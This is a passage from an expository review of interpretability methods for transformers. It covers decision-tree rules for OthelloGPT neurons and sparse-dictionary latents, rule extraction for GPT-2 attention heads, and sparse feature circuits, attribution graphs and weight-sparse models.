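The model also uses this board. When researchers edit it along the probes' directions, the model predicts moves that are legal on the edited board (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Singh and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the activations after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, no better than guessing among three options, so there is no second linear copy of the board in those activations.

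A probe might still score well without tracking flips, because many discs keep their colour for a long time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the linear probe with a baseline that uses only the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The probe reached 0.99 accuracy and closed 92 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. *MetaOthello* (2026) also found linear representations of the board in models trained on variants of the rules.

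### Fitting a tree to every neuron

Each transformer layer has attention heads followed by a small feedforward network, the *MLP*, whose units are usually called *neurons*. Each MLP in OthelloGPT has 2,048 neurons, and in 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues found many that seemed to follow explicit rules. For example, neuron 421 in layer 1 responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the model's internal representation of the board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

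This rule is only approximate because it leaves out who owned B4 and C4. It sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the error. Lin and colleagues concluded that OthelloGPT probably relies on many local rules (a "bag of heuristics") instead of one general procedure. They also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect the patterns that make a particular move legal.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a tree to each neuron. The tree can ask about 320 yes-or-no inputs: whether each of the 64 squares is mine, yours or empty (192 inputs), which square the last move was on (64), and which discs it flipped (64). They trained the trees on 6,000 games and limited them to four questions per path. Because a neuron's activation is a number, each leaf holds an average activation instead of a yes or no. The measure of fit is

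R² = 1 − (squared error of the tree) / (squared error of always predicting the average).

In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 per cent) had an R² above 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a tree can meet it and still fail to explain almost 30 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activation.

Singh and colleagues found that the trees fitted the neurons better than two simpler methods, *Lasso* and *RIPPER*. Lasso fits a weighted sum in which most weights are zero, and RIPPER is an older algorithm that learns a list of if-then rules. Lasso is weak on patterns that require several conditions to hold together. For example, C0 is a legal move if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. A weighted sum rises with each condition that holds, so Lasso's prediction increases even when only two of the three hold. A tree can keep its prediction at zero until all three hold.

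The trees also tended to pick the parts of the internal board that a neuron reads, as shown by its incoming weights. The trees' most important inputs overlapped with these parts more than those of lasso or RIPPER did.

In another version, Singh and colleagues replaced the true board with the probes' readings of the model's internal board, and the trees did about as well. Like the invented review tree over SAE latents, these trees split on quantities that the model itself computes, but each of their splits has an exact meaning that anyone can check against the real board.

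The depth limit leaves some patterns out. Across all lines on the board, 960 patterns can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. Each pattern has three to eight conditions, and a path with four questions can't fully check the 428 patterns that have five or more. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees may miss such long patterns, although the long ones probably matter less often in play.

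### Replacing neurons and removing them

Singh and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention to test whether the model uses the neurons in the way the trees suggest.

In the first, they used the trees' predictions to overwrite the activations of the neurons with an R² above 0.7, in several whole layers at once. They left out layer 7, which seems to clean up the final output and doesn't follow simple rules. The model still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output probabilities changed little. When they instead removed the same neurons, or fixed each at its average activation, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

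The result is still a hybrid, because more than half of the neurons in layer 5 had no good tree and were left unchanged, as were all the attention heads. The replacement trees were also given the true board from a record of the game, so this test doesn't show that trees could work out the board.

The second intervention tests individual rules. The high-activation leaves of a neuron's tree give a rule that any one of several patterns can satisfy, so the researchers can look up the neurons whose rules a given pattern satisfies. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They set the neurons for the first pattern to zero, then measured the move's probability in positions with only the first pattern and in positions with only the second. The positions with only the second pattern are the control,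 because the zeroed neurons should matter less there.

| Effect on the legal move | All 60 squares (pattern / control) | 48 squares outside the central 16 (pattern / control) |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, in points | 5.7 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% / 9.4% | 34.4% / 7.9% |
| Fell below 5% of its original value | 19.1% / 6.2% | 23.9% / 4.0% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% / 1.5% | 7.7% / 0.76% |

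On the strictest measure, and leaving out the 12 squares next to the starting discs, the effect was ten times as large for the intended pattern as for the control (0.077 compared with 0.0076). Singh and colleagues excluded those squares because the results there were worse, possibly because the squares share more neurons. Over all 60 squares, the effect was about four times as large. This figure is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on a choice made after seeing the results.

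The rules identify neurons that matter for the right pattern. But even on the 48 outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the positions. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has other ways of predicting the same moves that their trees miss.

### Parts that don't follow rules

Some of what the trees miss probably isn't rule-like. Singh and colleagues cite work by Jim Maar (2025) on how OthelloGPT tracks disc colours from one move to the next. In Maar's account, the attention heads take something like a weighted average of each disc's colour at earlier moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves where the disc flipped. If-then rules describe an average poorly, for the same reason that trees are bad at adding up evidence.

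Maar also tested whether single neurons carry out the flips according to rules. Each rule covered one line of discs, such as "flip the one disc between the new move and C2". Maar matched neurons to rules by how much each neuron's activation rose when the rule applied. For each move, Maar then kept only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed all the others at their average activations. In most layers, the internal board was no more accurate than when every neuron was fixed. It was more accurate only in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that most were left unfixed.

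This was surprising because the individual neurons Maar had looked at beforehand fitted the rules well. Maar tested only one family of rules and calls the result mild evidence against the idea that single neurons implement them. The test was also stricter than that of Singh and colleagues, who showed that removing rule-like neurons does damage, because Maar tested whether such neurons are enough without the rest.

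### Rules for sparse features on a smaller board

If raw neurons mix several features, as superposition predicts, a sparse dictionary might give units that are easier to describe. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried this with a smaller transformer, which has six layers and plays Othello on a six-by-six board. Of the model's top predictions, 99.62 per cent are legal moves.

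Zhang trained a sparse autoencoder and a *transcoder* for every layer. A transcoder has the same design as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reproducing its own input, so its latents represent steps of the MLP's computation. Inserting any one of these 12 dictionaries into the model lowered its accuracy by no more than about a third of a percentage point. When no rule fits a latent, poor reconstruction is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

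For each latent, Zhang fitted a tree that predicts whether it fires. Each tree could be up to ten questions deep and could use about 700 yes-or-no inputs, including recent moves, the directions of flips and the stage of the game. The table shows the percentages of latents whose trees had f-scores above 0.99 and above 0.90.

| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
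|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1 | 84.9 | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 67.5 | 20.7 | 63.8 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 48.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 57.6 | 10.2 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 70.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |

Nearly exact rules are much rarer in later layers. In layer 0, many latents record a single fact, such as that nobody has played on square 8 yet. The pattern is less clear at the lower threshold, where the transcoder's last layer does better than the three before it. Zhang doesn't consider this much of a success, because most of that layer's trees are too deep and complicated for a person to understand.

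The latents that the model needs most show the same decline. Zhang removed the least active latents from each transcoder for as long as accuracy held up. Of the latents that remained, 150 of 291 in layer 0 had a nearly exact rule, compared with two of 800 in layer 5.

Singh and colleagues found the opposite, with rule-like neurons clustered in layers 5 and 6 of eight. One possible reason is that OthelloGPT's early neurons each mix several simple facts, which a dictionary would separate, but nobody has tested this on the same model. Zhang argues that superposition lowered Singh and colleagues' scores, but the two sets of scores are hard to compare. Zhang's trees were deeper, had twice as many inputs and only had to predict whether a latent fires, while R² measures how well a tree predicts the exact activation.

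Zhang also tested whether a stronger method than a single tree would help by fitting a random forest of 100 trees to each latent. Both the single tree and the forest had an f-score above 0.90 for about 70 per cent of the latents. Only the forest exceeded 0.90 for 13.3 per cent of transcoder latents and 7.7 per cent of autoencoder latents. Neither did for 13.1 per cent of transcoder latents and 20.0 per cent of autoencoder latents. Zhang concludes that both methods lacked suitable inputs for this last group, which seems likely, although they could also fail with the same inputs because a latent adds up many small pieces of evidence.

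Six interventions, all on positions from a single game, suggest that the model uses these latents. In one, Zhang swapped the activations of two layer 0 latents, one that fires when the latest move is on square 32 and one that fires when it is on square 18. The probability of the moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7 to 0.2 per cent, and that of the one move that is legal only after 18 rose from 0.05 to 14.1 per cent. In another, Zhang switched off nine layer 4 latents that indicate an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that is legal only without that disc rose from 0.02 to 7.37 per cent, but that of moves that are legal only with it fell only from 25.68 to 21.84 per cent, so the model evidently still had some information about the disc. Zhang presents these interventions as case studies, so they don't show how often intervening on a latent would work.

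### Deriving rules for an attention head

Attention heads need a different kind of rule because they combine information from several positions in a text. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive such rules for GPT-2 small. Several of them had also worked on the transformers that convert directly into programs, but here they start from an ordinary language model.

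At position t in a text, an attention head gives every position i up to t a weight a(t, i), and the weights add up to 1. It then collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Friedman and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write the head's input and its output as sums of latents. They can then express the activation of one output latent, u, in terms of the input latents:

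u(t) = max(0, Σᵢ a(t, i) × Σₖ fₖ(i) V(k))

a(t, i) = exp(s(t, i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(t, j))

s(t, i) = Σ_q Σₖ f_q(t) fₖ(i) A(q, k)

Here fₖ(i) is the strength of input latent k at position i. The *value score* V(k) is how much latent k raises or lowers u when the head reads it. The *attention score* A(q, k) is how strongly latent q at the current position (the *query*) draws the head to latent k at an earlier or the same position (the *key*). Both scores come directly from the weights. If dₖ is the direction of latent k, e is the direction that u reads, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weight matrices, then

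V(k) = dₖ · W_Vᵀe and A(q, k) = d_q · W_QᵀW_K dₖ.

The formulas lead to three kinds of rule. Friedman and colleagues illustrate them with a latent that makes "English" more likely as the next word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "speak" has an attention score of 2 with "Canada", whose value score is +1, and an attention score of 3 with "Montreal", whose value score is −1. Suppose also that all other scores are zero and every active latent has a strength of 1.

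- **Skip-gram rule:** "Canada … speak → English". In "In Canada most people speak", the weight on "Canada" is e² / (e² + 4) = 0.65, so the latent fires with a strength of 0.65. The words in between don't have to match anything.
- **Absence rule:** "Montreal … speak ↛ English". In "In Montreal, Canada, most people speak", "Montreal" gets a weight of 0.60 and "Canada" only 0.22. The total is −0.38, so the latent doesn't fire.
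- **Counting rule:** if "Canada" appears n times and "Montreal" m times, the latent fires when e²n is greater than e³m, or when n is more than about 2.7 times m. Three mentions of "Canada" outweigh one of "Montreal".

Someone who looks only at the texts on which a latent fires most strongly can easily miss the last two kinds. None of those texts would mention Montreal, so they would have no reason to think that "Montreal" matters.

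### Choosing and testing the attention rules

The input dictionary has 24,576 latents, which gives about 604 million pairs of a key and a query for each output latent. Friedman and colleagues first take the 100 keys with the highest value scores and, for each key, the 100 queries with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs. They then rank these pairs in one of two ways. The simpler ranking multiplies the pair's attention score by its value score. The other calculates how much the output latent's activation would change, averaged over some training texts, if the pair's attention score were scaled up or down slightly. The second ranking therefore takes into account how often a pair occurs.

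The description of an output latent is a list of its top query-key pairs, joined by "or". It predicts that the latent fires if, for any pair on the list, the query is active at the current token and the key is active at that token or an earlier one. One latent in the first layer needs only the pair "If … then", while another that responds to many phrases about cars needs a longer list.

Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every head. They report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most latents well. With short lists, the ranking by effect on the activation caught more of the cases where a latent fires (higher recall), but its lists also predicted firing wrongly more often (lower precision). In higher layers, the lists needed more rules and still generally had lower f-scores.

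The decline may partly come from the content of those layers. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. It reports mostly simple latents in the first layers, such as those for single tokens or pairs of neighbouring tokens, and more abstract latents in the middle layers. But the latents become less abstract again near the end, so abstraction can't fully explain the decline. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input latents may be a poor choice of units.

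They looked for absence rules separately. For each output latent, they took its best key and query and searched for a *distractor*, another key that attracts more attention from the same query but has a negative value score. They report absence rules for over a fourth of first-layer latents in the abstract, but over a third in the introduction. The rules become more common in higher layers, and a majority of latents across all layers have them. Of the texts that match a skip-gram rule, 5 to 25 per cent also contain the distractor, so absence rules usually have no effect even though many latents have them.

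Even the majority figure may overstate how much distractors matter, because a key counts even if its value score is only slightly negative. One latent fires at the end of web addresses, on the pattern ":// … com", but not if the address contains "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, compared with +0.119 for "://", so "twitter" works almost entirely by drawing attention away. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of distractors on latents in the first layer by adding distracting words to the start of texts. The output latents became weaker with each added word. But any extra word takes up some attention, so a comparison with neutral words would be needed to measure how much of the drop comes from the distractor.

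Only a few examples support counting rules. In one, a first-layer latent tends to fire more strongly the more often "games" has appeared.

The main test of the skip-gram rules was also easy. For each latent, half the examples were the texts on which it fired most strongly, and half were random texts on which it didn't fire. A random text rarely resembles the first group, so a rule that is much too broad can still look precise. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 1,000, and its rule catches 90 per cent of these cases but also fires wrongly on 2 per cent of all other tokens. The rule's precision would be 98 per cent on equal numbers of firing and non-firing examples, but only about 4 per cent in ordinary text. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favours recall over precision and leaves out texts on which a latent fires only weakly. Zhang's trees may have a milder version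 of this problem, since they were fitted to equal numbers of firing and non-firing positions.

Friedman and colleagues also didn't test GPT-2 with any of its heads replaced by their rules. Their results show that short lists can often predict when a latent fires strongly, but not that GPT-2 would behave the same way if the lists replaced the heads.

### Why Othello is an easy case

Othello's main advantage over language is that people know the right vocabulary in advance. The answers to three questions about each square describe the whole board, and the board and whose turn it is determine which moves are legal. Most of these questions also have much better coverage than a typical word, because a square is often empty in the first half of a game and occupied in the second.

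The 960 patterns that the model has to learn are already if-then rules, so a researcher knows what a good rule for a neuron would look like before fitting any trees. Because the training games consist of random legal moves, the model only has to learn the rules of the game, not strategy.

Even so, researchers first chose the wrong vocabulary. In Zhang's model, the best linear probe was 98.0 per cent accurate for "mine" and "yours" but only 75.5 per cent accurate for black and white. With black and white as labels, every rule about a legal move would also need two versions, one for each player's turn. Researchers could find the better labels because there were few alternatives and they could check each one against the real board. A language model that reads product reviews has no equivalent of the board to check labels against. Its latents are the closest thing to a vocabulary, and their labels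 are often inexact.

### From parts to the whole model

To explain a whole model with rules for its individual parts, researchers would need rules for nearly all the parts that matter. They don't have these even for OthelloGPT, where more than half of the layer 5 neurons have no good tree and the attention heads seem to work by averaging.

They would also need to describe what each part does when it fires, because the trees only describe when it fires. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons that best track whether the last move flipped the disc on G2. Two of them write "G2 is theirs" to the internal board, as expected. The other two respond to the same event but have a different effect.

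The rules must then fit together, so that one layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, with activation strengths accurate enough for the next rule to work. Friedman and colleagues list several steps that are still missing, including explaining how several heads jointly produce one feature, how the MLPs change the features, and how features combine across layers. The obvious final test is to replace every part with its rules at the same time, since errors that are harmless in one layer may add up over many.

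Even if all of this worked, the result might be unreadable. In the first layer of GPT-2, rules can be written in terms of words, but in the second, each rule's key and query are latents that need rules of their own. Suppose every latent needs 100 rules, each with one key and one query. Describing a second-layer latent in terms of words then takes 100 × 100 × 100 = 1 million rules, and a third-layer latent takes 100 × 1 million × 1 million, or 10¹⁴. The same multiplication made DeepRED's rule sets so large. Attribution graphs avoid it, for one prompt at a time, by keeping the intermediate latents in the description and showing how they connect.

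## What feature circuits explain instead

A decision tree over latents takes a latent such as "a problem has been put right" as given. A *feature circuit* shows what produces that latent and how the model uses it. It is a graph whose nodes are latents and whose links show how strongly each latent raises or lowers later latents and the model's answer. Researchers build these graphs in two main ways.

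### Scoring latents by their effect on the answer

Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues developed *sparse feature circuits*, a method that ranks the latents of sparse autoencoders by their estimated effect on the model's output. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, followed their approach on Google's Gemma-2-2B.

The procedure starts with two nearly identical prompts that have different answers. For the review model, one could end in "but the replacement works" (answer "yes") and the other in "but the replacement broke" (answer "no"). The direct way to test a latent is to run the model on the first prompt, overwrite the latent's activation with its value from the second, and measure the change in the output. But 10,700 to 31,100 latents differed between the two prompts in Li and Subramani's pairs, and each would need its own run. The method therefore estimates all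 the effects at once:

score = (a′ − a) × slope

Here a is the latent's activation on the first prompt and a′ is its activation on the second. The slope is how fast the log-probability of the correct answer changes as the latent's activation rises. A single backward pass through the network gives the slope for every latent.

The estimate can fail badly when the effect levels off. Suppose the log-probability of "yes" rises by 1 as a latent goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If the latent is at 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, the slope on the first prompt is zero, so the score is zero too, even though setting the latent to 0 would lower the log-probability by 1. A more accurate version averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. At activations of 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, the slopes are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.6 and the score is −2 × 0.6 = −1.2,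 which is much closer to the true effect of −1.

The researcher then keeps the latents with the strongest scores. To describe a task instead of a single prompt, she repeats this on many prompts and keeps the latents that recur. The part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in the model as a fixed term, so inserting the autoencoder doesn't change the output. She then tests the result by ablating the latents she kept, which should make the model's answers worse if she chose the right ones.

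### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a five-stage method for tracing the individual steps between latents. The Anthropic team worked with an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

A cross-layer transcoder, like Zhang's transcoders for Othello, predicts the MLPs' outputs. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. An ordinary transcoder often needs a chain of near-copies to represent one concept across layers. On an analogy prompt about capitals, one such chain had seven steps, all "Copenhagen" latents, which the cross-layer version replaced with latents in the first layer. This shortens graphs but can also hide steps that the original model takes.

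The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million latents for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor common in AI data centres.

With the transcoder in place of its MLPs, the research model predicted the same next token as before on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. A fidelity of 50 per cent is well above chance when the model chooses among a whole vocabulary, though it would be useless for a yes-or-no surrogate. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a smaller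 transcoder for GPT-2 small reached 59 per cent token accuracy.

To correct the transcoders' errors on one prompt, the researcher runs the original model on that prompt, records the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's output, and adds that difference back as an *error node*. She also freezes the attention patterns (how heavily each position weights each earlier one) and the normalisation factors at their values for this prompt. The corrected model matches the original exactly on this prompt, but the corrections guarantee that match, so it is no evidence that the latents explain anything.

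**Compute the links.** With these parts frozen, the input to each latent is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The link from latent s to latent t has strength

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, including those through the frozen attention heads. If a "say Austin" latent receives 3 from "Texas", 2 from "say a capital" and −0.5 from an error node, its total input is 4.5, and it fires if that exceeds its threshold.

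Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output through all paths and discards the weakest nodes and links. The default settings keep about one in ten nodes and one in 500 links, and lower the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default leaves 55 nodes and a looser setting leaves 236. Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so people group similar latents by hand into *supernodes*.

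### How much of a graph is error

Nobody can interpret an error node or trace it further back. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for how much of a graph avoids such nodes. Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from one latent and 20 per cent from an error node, and that latent gets 70 per cent of its own input from the prompt and 30 per cent from another error node. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that comes all the way from the prompt, or 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The *completeness score* gives partial credit. It averages the explained share of each node's input, weighted by the node's influence on the output:

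(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.76.

One published graph for the research model has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80 before pruning. The replacement score means that 39 per cent of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders in each layer, the replacement score for the same prompt was 0.37.

Some graphs consist almost entirely of error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what in the request had triggered the refusal.

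### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to many prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their introductory example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised the whole association. After grouping, the main part of the graph looks like this:

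```
Dallas ------------> Texas -----------+
   |                                  |
   +----------- shortcut -------------+---> say Austin ---> "Austin"
                                      |
capital -------> say a capital -------+
```

The word "Dallas" activates latents for Dallas, which activate latents for Texas. Separately, "capital" activates latents that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital latents activate latents for saying "Austin". "Dallas" also activates the "Austin" latents directly, without going through Texas.

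Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" latents, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

In the strongest test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of latents for California. When they suppressed the Texas latents on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the answer depends on the intermediate step.

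A decision tree could match Haiku's answers to such prompts with one leaf per city, giving "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland. The tree could have perfect fidelity and still not show that Haiku represents the state on the way to the answer. The graph shows that step, but only for Dallas. Finding out whether Haiku also takes two steps for Fresno requires another graph.

Some interventions are less convincing. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of latents at once, keep attention frozen, and report results for the layer where the change has the largest effect. In a broader check of the research model, they compared one latent's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first latent, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later but much worse after many layers.

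The examples were also selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### What a graph of one prompt leaves out

Because the method freezes attention, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. This matters most for copying, which ordinary if-then rules describe badly. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku's graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It omits the interesting step, which is matching the second "Aunt" with the first. Similarly, when Haiku chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B without showing how the model picked 1945.

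Graphs also leave out latents that don't fire, even when their inactivity determines the answer. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that other latents suppress when a question mentions a familiar name. By default, a graph for a question about Michael Jordan won't show these suppressed latents. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Friedman and colleagues' absence rules for attention heads are easy to miss for a similar reason.

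Long inputs are a practical obstacle. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether generated code is correct, keeps at most 8,192 latents per graph and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. Many product reviews would exceed that length.

Goodfire tested how far an explanation from one prompt applies to similar prompts. Michael Hanna and colleagues had already found how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons promote two-digit numbers above the last two digits of the starting year and suppress those below. Goodfire made an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt, then examined the most influential latents on prompts with about 100 other starting years.

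The top latent for the answer "18" promoted years above 12 and suppressed earlier ones, which is right for a war that began in 1711. But it had much the same effect whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 for a war that began in 1790. Another latent affected the answer only for starting years between 6 and 14. These latents help explain the answer for 1711, but they don't give the general rule "pick a later year". Other latents presumably affect the answer for other years, and finding them would require graphs for those years.

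### Circuits and trees compared

| | Tree surrogate | Sparse feature circuit | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Which inputs get which answer | Which latents matter for the answers to a task | The steps from a prompt to one output token |
| Units | Words, questions or latents | SAE latents | Transcoder latents, prompt tokens and error nodes |
| Scope | All inputs like those in the sample | One prompt, or the prompts of one task | One prompt |
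| Size | At most 32 rules with five questions per path | 226 latents on average in Li and Subramani's tests | Often hundreds of nodes after pruning |
| Test of correctness | Fidelity on new inputs | Ablating the latents | Changing latents and checking the predicted effects |
| Main blind spot | Steps inside the model | Latents that differ from prompt to prompt | Why attention moves information |

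The methods can fail independently. A tree over reviews might have 95 per cent fidelity but split on a latent that the model never uses, while an attribution graph might correctly trace one review without explaining the next. Graphs for a few reviews from each leaf could help check whether the model's steps involve the latents on the path to that leaf. This would test the tree's rules more strictly than fidelity does, but only on the reviews chosen.

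### Does a task have a circuit?

If a circuit explains how a model does addition, it should be much the same for 47 + 63 as for 12 + 35, and it should differ from the circuit for an unrelated task. Li and Subramani call these properties *consistency* and *specificity*. They tested for both in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, finding the right name in a sentence, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

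For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units in at least half of these prompt circuits. They measured consistency as *reuse*, the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they ablated circuits and tested accuracy on 200 new prompts. The *specificity gap* is the fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average fall from ablating each of the other five tasks' circuits. If accuracy on addition falls 60 points when its own circuit is ablated and an average of 58 points when another task's circuit is ablated, the gap is 2 points, so the circuit isn't specific to addition.

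They did this with large components (attention heads and whole MLPs) and with single MLP neurons. For Gemma-2-2B, they also used SAE latents.

| Unit | Median reuse, five models | Specificity gap, five models | Reuse, Gemma-2-2B | Specificity gap, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 9.4% | 29.7% |
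| SAE latents | not tested | not tested | 17.3% | 28.3% |

(For Gemma-2-2B, the gaps are percentages of the model's normal accuracy. Reuse is a range over the six tasks for heads and MLPs and an average for the other units.)

Circuits of large components are consistent, but they aren't specific to a task because they consist largely of the same MLPs whatever the task. Ablating the circuit for science questions therefore damages addition about as much as ablating the circuit for addition. Circuits of neurons are task-specific but inconsistent. Circuits of latents were much like those of neurons, but about a tenth of the size.

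The name task shows that a circuit shared across prompts can omit what determines the answer. Given "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", the model should answer "Frodo". In Gemma-2-2B, 256 latents recurred on at least half of these prompts, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating the top latents for each prompt made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while those that select the name change with the prompt. A description of the whole task would need a variable for the name, as the rule for copying did.

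Low reuse is also a problem for trees over latents. If most of the latents that matter for one prompt don't matter for most others, few of them will make good splits, and the tree will have the same coverage problem as a tree over words.

These results depend on how the researchers find the circuits. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods, and the large-component circuits they found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average (the number of shared components divided by the number of all the components in either circuit). With their main method, circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. The contrast between large components and neurons held for both methods, but it is hard to defend a claim that any one set of components is "the circuit" for a task.

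The evidence on latents is preliminary, since it comes from one small model and doesn't include cross-layer transcoders. Reuse might also rise if people grouped latents with the same role. Ameisen and colleagues took 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that fired on all of them, although several promoted the word in different contexts. Counting these as one supernode would make the 12 circuits look more alike, but someone would have to decide which latents belong together.

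### Links that hold for every prompt

Ameisen and colleagues say the ideal is a circuit whose units and links keep the same meaning on every input. A cross-layer transcoder already has some fixed links. Leaving attention aside, the weight between two latents depends only on the direction the earlier one writes and the direction the later one reads.

Millions of latents share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, even if the two never fire on the same text. Because of this *interference*, many of the strongest weights for a latent that makes the model name a game led to unrelated latents. Weighting each link by how often its two latents fire together removes much of the interference, but it also hides links through which one latent reliably stops another from firing, because those two never fire together.

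Restricting the inputs works better for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining links made sense. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku combines the last digits, 6 and 9, to give a last digit of 5. Other paths estimate the size of the total, and all the paths together give 95. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, with the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. This account of the behaviour is general, but it covers a task where people can list every input.

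Another idea is to train transcoders to be *sparsely connected*, so that each latent depends on only a few earlier ones. Training learns a single mask for all prompts that keeps or removes each possible link, with a penalty for every link kept. The mask can keep links that suppress a latent as well as links that activate it. The number of possible links is a serious obstacle, since 10 million latents spread evenly over 17 layers have about 47 trillion possible links. Feature splitting also makes the links harder to prune, because a later latent may need links to many narrow latents instead of one broad one. The design still takes its attention patterns from the original model.

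### Training a model with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained sparse transformers on Python code instead of trying to explain an ordinary model. They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

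They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm removed as many nodes as possible while keeping performance at a set level, fixing every removed node at its average activation. At the same task performance, the remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

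The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 links. An early MLP produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position, where it determines the closing mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains why the head attends where it does. It also applies wherever the opening mark appears.

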